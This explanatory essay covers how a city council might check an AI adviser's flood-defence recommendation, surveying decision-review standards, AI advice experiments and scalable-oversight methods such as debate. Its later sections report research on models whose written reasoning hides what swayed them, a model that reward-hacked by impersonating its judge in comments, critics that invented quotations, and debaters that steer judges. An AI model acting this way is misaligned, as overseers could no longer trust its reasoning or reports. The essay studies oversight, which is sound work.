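Outcomes can still be useful evidence when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A disaster might suggest that someone ignored a warning. A reviewer who has the complete file from the day of the vote needs that clue much less.

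### What a good decision contains

In *Decision Quality*, Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016) list six elements that decision analysts look for: a suitable frame, good alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and a commitment to act. They consider a decision only as good as its weakest element. The adviser could compare the wall and the buyout perfectly and still give poor advice if it overlooked a better alternative, such as raising the houses or buying only the lowest streets.

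Baron and Hershey quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who wrote that judging a decision must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The adviser's 80% is only the odds. Suppose the buyout has an 80% chance of costing $100 million less than the wall and a 20% chance of costing $500 million more. It would probably be cheaper, but on average it would cost $20 million more. A reviewer can notice that the adviser left out the stakes without knowing anything about the sea.

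### The standards for intelligence reports

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, American intelligence agencies adopted common standards for written analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets them out. Among other things, a report should:

- describe how good its sources are
- explain how uncertain its judgements are and why
- separate evidence from assumptions
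- consider alternative explanations
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgements.

The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Accurate judgement is another standard, but a reviewer usually can't assess it when the report arrives.

Reviewers often disagree about the rest. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on the directive. The reliability of individual ratings was poor despite training, but that of averages over several raters was good to excellent. They recommend using at least three raters.

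Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable. If two raters' scores have a correlation of r, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of n raters is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.4, reliability is 0.67 for three raters and 0.84 for eight. Reliability here measures only whether another group of raters would give similar scores. Raters who all prefer confident, tidy prose will agree with each other even when the content is wrong.

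The council could have three officials score the adviser's report separately. They should check more than its headings, because a language model can easily write a section on alternatives that had no effect on its conclusion.

### Scoring each aspect before the whole

Once officials form an overall impression of the buyout, it may affect how they interpret every detail. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes a procedure designed to prevent this. The decision-makers first agree on the aspects that matter. Different people then rate each aspect from its own evidence, without seeing the other ratings. Only after all the ratings are complete does the group discuss the overall choice, and it may then use intuition.

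The idea comes from job interviews. In a 2022 interview quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman says that structured interviews are clearly better than unstructured ones, although neither predicts success at work very well. He expects structure to help people compare options too, but evidence from hiring can't show how much it would help with a choice like the council's.

The council might choose four aspects: the cost to the city, flood protection, the effect on residents, and how easily the city could change course later. Housing officials would rate the effect on residents without seeing the cost figures. If an AI rates the aspects too, staff should use a new session for each. The buyout might do well on cost and very badly for residents, a trade-off that the adviser's 80% doesn't show. The council would still have to decide how much each aspect counts.

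### The tests courts apply to expert methods

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's methods before letting a jury hear the conclusions. A judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

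These tests clearly apply when an expert witness relies on AI, but less clearly when the witness presenting the output isn't testifying as an expert. In an example reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

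A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would close this gap. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported mixed comments and recommended no action for the time being, but it revised the draft for further study. Under the revised text, anyone offering AI output without an expert witness would have to establish that the output:

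1. will help the judge or jury
2. rests on sufficient facts or data
3. comes from reliable principles and methods
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests.

Any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, a group that campaigns on court rules, notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

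The fourth requirement would already be useful to the council, because an AI that forecasts floods well may not give good advice about moving a neighbourhood. But nobody can supply an error rate for AI advice on choices between walls and buyouts, so this way of reviewing a method also needs a track record. A judge can exclude unreliable evidence and continue the trial, but the council still has to choose between walls and buyouts if it ignores its adviser.

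### Whether better reasoning gives better answers

Marcoci and colleagues measured whether raters agree, not whether the reports they rate highly are more accurate. Research on forecasters gives some support to judging reasoning. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) analysed the written explanations of people in forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters used comparison classes more and did more to weigh conflicting views. Training and teamwork that improved accuracy also moved people's explanations in this direction.

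But a more rigorous procedure doesn't always help. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which an analyst compares each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. Analysts trained in the method were better at assessing how useful the information was, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of untrained colleagues, so a reviewer who graded them on method would have preferred the less accurate group. Making the probabilities add up correctly and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61%.

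Finding a serious flaw may be more informative than finding none. Suppose reviewers find one in the reasoning behind 20% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and the council initially gives the advice a 50% chance of being right. Finding a flaw would lower that probability to 29%, while finding none would raise it only to 62%.

The staff could estimate such figures from the past decisions they use to test the adviser. Reviewers would score the adviser's reasoning on each case before learning what happened, so that outcome bias doesn't affect their scores. The staff would then check whether the forecasts were more accurate in cases where the reasoning scored higher.

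### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Reviewers also tend to assume that the stated reasons led to the conclusion. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Both people and AI models can invent reasons after the fact, but researchers can rerun the same question on a model thousands of times and measure how often it does this.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and selected the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had evidently influenced those answers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful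 explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

A model's stated reasoning can also be misleading without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing is larger than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Stronger models did much better on this test, but it can detect only reasoning that leads to a contradiction.

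The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that results with simple hints are too pessimistic, because a model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out. When METR made the hints too complex to use without written working, the models nearly always revealed them. A fifty-year cost comparison probably needs written working too, so the adviser's calculations may be fairly informative. But a general leaning towards buyouts could affect every assumption in the calculation without appearing in the text, because it requires no working.

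All of these models are old, so the council should test its own. If the adviser says its recommendation depends on rapid sea-level rise, the staff can open a new session, give the adviser a much lower forecast and see what it recommends. If it still recommends the buyout but gives a different reason, sea level probably wasn't decisive. Either way, the staff should check whether each reason is true of the city, because the estimated cost of a new road, for example, can be right or wrong whether or not it influenced the model.

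### What advice does to the reader

Seeing an AI's answer can make reviewers less willing to admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

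In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, the share fell from 35% to 1%. Across the experiments, people without a financial incentive got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

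Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When they earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In the last two experiments, where people were reminded of the payments before every question, they declined 7% or 8% of the questions with AI, compared with about 40% without it. Larger stakes might help more. Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right and following it would often be sensible.

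A council might hope to avoid these human weaknesses by having a second AI review the first one's reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI overseers on 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one, and the customer reviews shown to the overseer always included evidence of any error. The researchers varied whether each review named the restaurant it described. They also varied the account of how the first AI had done its work, so every overseer judged every recommendation several times, with no account, with a short summary and with detailed lists of checks. When a recommendation was wrong, the most elaborate account listed the broken requirement as verified.

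Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the account. But detailed accounts made them reject more correct recommendations. When the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most elaborate one. Most of the increase came from three open-weight models. The worst of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% to rejecting 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. False rejections were much less common when the reviews named the restaurant, but the three open-weight models still made more of them as the claimed checking became more thorough.

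An overseer's rejection is therefore weaker evidence that a recommendation is wrong when it follows a detailed account. If the recommendation is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, rejection raises the probability that it is wrong to about 72% with no account and 62% with a detailed one. The staff should state which option each piece of evidence is about, keep the adviser's description of its own checks short, and find out how often the overseer rejects work they know to be correct. The council worries more that a persuasive account would hide an error that the evidence doesn't reveal, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues can't show whether this happens.

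### Deciding separately

Usually, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compare this with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only after a disagreement.

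Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The tree is right when:

- the first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- only the first person is right, and so is the tiebreaker: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098
- only the AI is right, and so is the tiebreaker: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The total is about 83%, better than the AI alone. If the first person sees the advice instead, accuracy depends on how well that person tells good advice from bad. In the data Berger and colleagues studied, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the person in this example would be right only 75% of the time.

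The researchers simulated the tree using more than 41,000 recorded human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree beat AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

The tree kept its advantage in most of the 16 further comparisons where the AI explained its advice, doing better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. The explanations didn't consistently help people tell good advice from bad.

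Across the ten datasets, the tree did about 10 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the tree would be better only with an AI that is right more than about 53% of the time. The AIs in the datasets were right 77% of the time, but the council doesn't know how often its adviser is right. All the tasks also had two possible answers and a known solution.

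These results seem to conflict with the film experiments, since people took too little good advice in one and too much bad advice in the other. This may be because people defend an answer they already have but readily adopt one when they have none, though neither study tested this directly. If this explanation is right, writing down an answer first protects reviewers from bad advice but also makes them slow to accept good advice, so someone who hasn't committed to either answer should settle the disagreement.

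### The order of work

Advice can also do harm by arriving before people have finished gathering evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational decision-maker who receives AI advice and then chooses how much further information to pay for. The advice can make the final decision worse on average, but only if the truth can take three or more forms.

In one example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps slightly, a severe one that it helps a lot, or one that it makes worse. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to cancel tests that would have led to better treatment. The doctor saves the cost of the tests, but the patient gets worse care on average. As the advice becomes more informative, the decision can get worse before it improves.

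The council faces far more than three possible futures, so its staff should start the ground survey and the interviews with residents before they read the adviser's report. A sensible order would be:

1. Agree on the aspects that matter and on what evidence to collect.
2. Collect the evidence, and have reviewers write down their own ratings and recommendation. "We don't know" should be an acceptable answer.
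3. Read the adviser's recommendation and the evidence for it, with each item labelled by option.
4. Read the full explanation, and check its claims and calculations.
5. If the reviewers and the adviser disagree, give the evidence to someone who has seen neither recommendation.

The council has already read the adviser's recommendation, so it needs new reviewers for the second step. These reviewers and the tiebreaker should come from outside the city, because anyone who has worked from the same flood report may share its errors. The tiebreaker should also give written reasons, since the council has only one case and a third vote could easily be wrong. Two AIs arguing the case before a judge would bring out more of the reasons, but a judge who has heard the arguments can no longer give an independent opinion.

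## Debate and task decomposition as aids to a weaker judge

The council's reviewers may know much less about seas, pumps and housing markets than the adviser whose work they review. Scalable oversight is the researchers' term for methods that a weaker judge can use to supervise a more capable AI. Most split a hard question into smaller ones until a person can answer what is left. In debate, one of the best-known methods, an opposing AI chooses which part the person should look at.

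### How an AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these steps:

1. Two AIs receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most useful true information.
5. Training rewards each AI for winning, and one can win only if the other loses.

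"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The AI arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

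In a debate between two AIs, the judge sees one line of argument out of a huge number, rather than a full list of the points for and against each option. But if both AIs are strong, the loser's failure to find a better reply is evidence about the arguments the judge didn't see. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game and counting the score.

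Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting primes shows how this could work. Suppose an AI claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. The judge can't count them, but can make the AI state how many there are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The AI then has to split that half again. After about twenty splits only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

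If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that computers can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with a million logic gates could compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most about 23 bits of the debate.

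### A debate about the sea wall

Suppose one AI argues that the buyout would cost the city less, and another argues that the wall would. Both accept the expected costs from the reference classes, $903 million for the buyout and $803 million for the wall, so they disagree only about what the wall would cost after it was built.

The AI defending the buyout puts upkeep and remaining flood damage at $160 million over fifty years, which makes the wall $60 million more expensive than the buyout. Its opponent accepts $40 million of this and challenges the other $120 million, which is for replacing the pumps behind the wall. The first AI says a set of pumps costs $30 million and lasts ten years in salt water, so the city would replace them four times. The second replies that they last twenty-five years, so the city would replace them once. That would save $90 million and make the wall $30 million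 cheaper than the buyout.

The city already runs the same kind of pump at the harbour. The judge opens the maintenance log, finds that staff installed a set in 1999 and replaced it in 2024, and rules for the AI defending the wall.

The judge needed no engineering knowledge to reach this verdict, and the debate identified one fact in a fifty-year cost model that was worth checking. But the log shows only that one argument for the buyout was wrong. It supports the wall only if the losing AI would have used a better argument if one existed. Both AIs also accepted the $803 million construction cost. If they are copies of the same model, they may share a mistaken belief about that cost that neither will challenge.

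### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI, and combines the answers. Unlike in debate, nobody argues for a side. The AI then learns to give the combined answer in one step. Copies of the improved AI help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to supply a correct answer at any stage, because the standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits the question and combines the answers.

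Christiano and colleagues list designing a transit system, a task close to the council's problem, among those too big for one person to judge. Their experiments used five much simpler computing tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a fixed program, rather than a person, split them up. The AI learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can break up real-world questions.

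*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced recursive reward modelling, which splits the evaluation of a finished piece of work into narrower tasks for helper AIs. People train the helpers on these tasks first. If an AI writes a fantasy novel, the helpers can summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that a person can judge the book without reading all of it. For the council, one helper could check the arithmetic in the adviser's report while another compared its house prices with sales records.

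The checks have to cover every aspect, because an AI trained this way may do anything on one that nobody assesses. It is also an open question whether small mistakes by the helpers lead to larger ones in the AI they help to train.

### Experiments with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptical. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time.

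Each condition had 448 sessions. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy, their accuracy was 60.0%, slightly below the 61.4% they started with. Most of the difference between the two conditions came from the mainstream judges. Among the sceptical judges, the difference was not statistically significant.

The council's situation has resembled consultancy all along. Consultancy did badly because judges were right in only 37% of the sessions where the consultant defended a falsehood, compared with about 84% of those where it defended the truth. If judges had reacted in the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would have matched debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful to an overseer who has little reason to trust the adviser.

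Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and recruited 507 people for five experiments. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them and then chose again. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

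Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This improvement was statistically significant, but the final score was only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy made no significant difference, with 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The percentages imply that only about 90 judges read a debate and 80 had a consultancy session. With so few judges, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

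Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Across the experiments where people judged the statements they had read about, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Style can also affect the verdict. In an experiment with 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tactics such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

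### Panels and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also grouped their human judges' answers into panels. The majority vote was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people. In a separate experiment, judges discussed the question after the debate, but this did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A council that uses a panel can therefore collect votes and confidence ratings before members talk to each other.

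Results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not given them any beliefs about the topic beforehand.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
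| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so debate could not help them much. The debates seem to have led Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, to abandon correct answers.

For the AI panels, the researchers instructed some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels of identical copies that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed models and personas showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding more copies of one model is unlikely to help much, since *When the Judge Changes,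 So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 or more between the errors of copies of a small model.

### When a critic helps

Consultancy may be an unfairly weak comparison if the consultant has to defend answers it would never have given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this by letting one AI defend its own solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct.

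The researchers tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, adding the critic made no difference.

The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a gain, judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as one more opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the council could ask another model for a single critique and have staff check each objection. But the council can't measure whether that critic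 is better than the staff at choosing between walls and buyouts.

Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly to train AIs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it against reward hacking, in which an AI learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

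With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more for tasks where nobody can measure it.

The critics learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solutions they were criticising. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably produce AIs that exploit the judge unless its designers restrict what the players can do. The council should therefore keep critiques short and look up every quotation.

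### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to calculate accuracy. The judges couldn't see the answers, so they were in the same position as the council in that respect. But this similarity alone doesn't show that debate would work as well on questions without known answers.

The trouble with this reply is that an answer key usually exists because some evidence settled the question, and that evidence can also help the debater who is right. The COVID-19 claims came with scientific papers that the debaters could cite, and a solution to a programming problem can be checked by running tests. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never shown. The city's case is similar because nobody can observe what the rejected option would have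 cost.

The theory has a similar limit. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), research on scalable oversight generally assumes there is some way to certify that an answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

The experiments are therefore good evidence about disputes like the one over the pumps, where a record exists and one side has a reason to find it. They provide very little evidence about disputes that end in a forecast for 2070 or a judgement about what a neighbourhood is worth. The judge would still declare a winner, and might feel more confident, but nobody has shown that the winner would usually be right.

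### Parts that still need judgement

The council's main question is one of the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, but some are still easy to supervise. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet people do it reliably. People are much less reliable at deciding which theories deserve belief. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether" despite the lack of evidence for it.

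Bowkis and colleagues make two objections to using debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling on such tasks. One is that the smaller questions still need judgement. An overseer who splits up the question of whether a new AI is safe must still decide how much an experiment on another model shows. The council would have to decide how closely four earlier relocations resemble its own. Existing methods depend on a person being able to answer each smaller question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree on the answers.

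Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The other objection is that no existing method recombines uncertain, related parts well. Suppose the judge gives a 60% chance to each of three developments (a faster rise in sea level, worse storms and more expensive upkeep), any one of which would make the wall cost more than the buyout. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If all three depend on how fast the ice sheets melt, and happen together or not at all, the chance is 60%. The judge could assess every part correctly and still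 not know which figure to use.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question can still help if people judge the parts better than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true. In the council's case, it is true of the pumps but not of the choice between saving money and keeping a neighbourhood together, because however the staff divide the question, one of the parts will be that same choice.

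### Protocols for hidden flaws and noisy judges

Computer scientists have been working on versions of debate that cope with some of these problems, including the obfuscated arguments problem, which came up in early experiments. A dishonest AI can divide an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the flaw, even when both AIs can detect that there is one. For example, if the council received a cost model with 10,000 linked assumptions, a critic might be confident that the total was wrong but unable to locate the error.

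In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the opponent's task. The first AI still divides its claim into parts, but the opponent only estimates the probability that each part is true. The first AI must then pick a part whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If the first AI has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't reliably show that the opponent's low estimates are unreasonable, and it loses.

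This protection requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the parts. The method rejects arguments that fail this condition, even correct ones. An earlier version of the proof defined the condition incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error. The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove that last limitation in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, so the guarantee holds for each question. In their protocol, the opponent can either pick a part of the argument to examine or win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose both sides agree to accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and the first AI lists two-thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers do, so at least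 a quarter of those on the list don't belong there. An opponent who picks a paper from the list at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and ten picks raise this to at least 94%. But if the AI says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the result, and the opponent wins by pointing this out.

The protocol partly answers the objection about recombination. The 25% doesn't depend on how the false papers are related, so the opponent doesn't have to assume they are independent. But the two sides must agree beforehand on the rule for combining the parts, and the judge must be right about the paper the opponent picks. The council has no agreed rule for combining sea levels, storms and the interests of 3,000 households.

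Some protocols also allow for a judge who makes mistakes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 protocol in which an AI states, for each step, the probability that the answer is yes. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and dispute that probability. The judge then answers the disputed question many times, and the average of those answers decides who wins.

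Averaging removes random mistakes but not the ones a judge makes every time, which are the kind people make on hard-to-supervise tasks. The proof is also far from giving a practical method. If an error in the judgements would change the final answer by the same amount, its formula requires millions of answers to the disputed question. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, who show that mistakes a judge repeats could let a dishonest debater win and suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

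### Steering a judge without lying

Holland and colleagues show that even if the debaters are honest and the verdict is right, a debater could influence what else the judge comes to believe. There are usually many ways to win a debate, and a debater can choose one that also promotes some other conclusion.

In one mathematical model of debate, each statement only has to be accurate to within a small margin. A debater can use that margin to give hints about a question that nobody has asked. The hint in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and small enough hints don't affect the debater's chance of winning.

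For example, an AI could support each of its claims about buyout prices with a true example from a town where the residents were happy to have moved. The judge would reach the right verdict on cost. But after twenty such examples, the council might also believe that moving is good for people, even though one side had picked every example and nobody had argued the opposite.

Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent check for a consistent slant over several rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits only the kind of steering in their model, which they haven't tested on people. More simply, the staff could choose the past cases at random and make both AIs use the same ones.

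### Testing a single adviser with random checks

An overseer who has only one adviser can use another idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Zhang and colleagues adapt this to a person questioning an AI. The AI makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the passed checks provide a fixed amount of evidence.

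A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the AI answers. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must meet 50 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random against the records. A faulty schedule then has at least a 1 in 50 chance of failing. The organiser doesn't need to know how the AI made the schedule, and a fluent explanation doesn't count towards accepting it.

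Adding checks catches more false claims, but it also rejects more true ones because people make mistakes. If a false claim passes each check at most 90% of the time, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 checks. But if the person misreads a record in one check out of a hundred and wrongly fails a true claim, that claim will pass all 29 only 75% of the time. Splitting a review into small checks helps only if each one is easy enough for the person to get right nearly every time.

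The council could check the adviser's timetable for moving 3,000 households by picking households at random and comparing their moving dates with the dates their new homes will be ready. Random checks work well if a bad timetable contains many conflicts. If it contains only one, each check has a 1-in-3,000 chance of finding it, and the staff would do better to have a simple program compare the dates for every household.

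Zhang and colleagues tried a version of the method on difficult test questions, with a second AI in place of the person. The answers that the second AI accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. The theory also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, such as "Every household has somewhere to go on moving day", which the staff can check. It excludes "The buyout is the better choice" because that depends partly on what the council values.

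## Deciding before the outcome is known

The council has to vote even if its checks haven't settled anything. Some arguments that an AI is safe depend on its decisions being good on average, with a few going wrong. A council with only one decision can't rely on an average, but it can often make the decision less final and prepare to learn from later results.

### The low-stakes assumption

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a simpler version of the problem of making AI safe, a "low-stakes" setting in which no small number of decisions matters much. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea. In this setting, if an AI does badly on a new kind of case, its developers can retrain it on those cases, and its average performance recovers before the mistakes add up to much.

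The formal version compares the AI with one that always acts as its developers intend. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the delay before retraining reflects a result, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall grows no faster than ρk√T. If ρ and k are both 1, and we ignore a constant factor, the shortfall is at most 100 over 10,000 decisions, an average of 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions, the average is at most 0.001. For one decision, the formula gives 1, which is the largest loss the decision could cause anyway.

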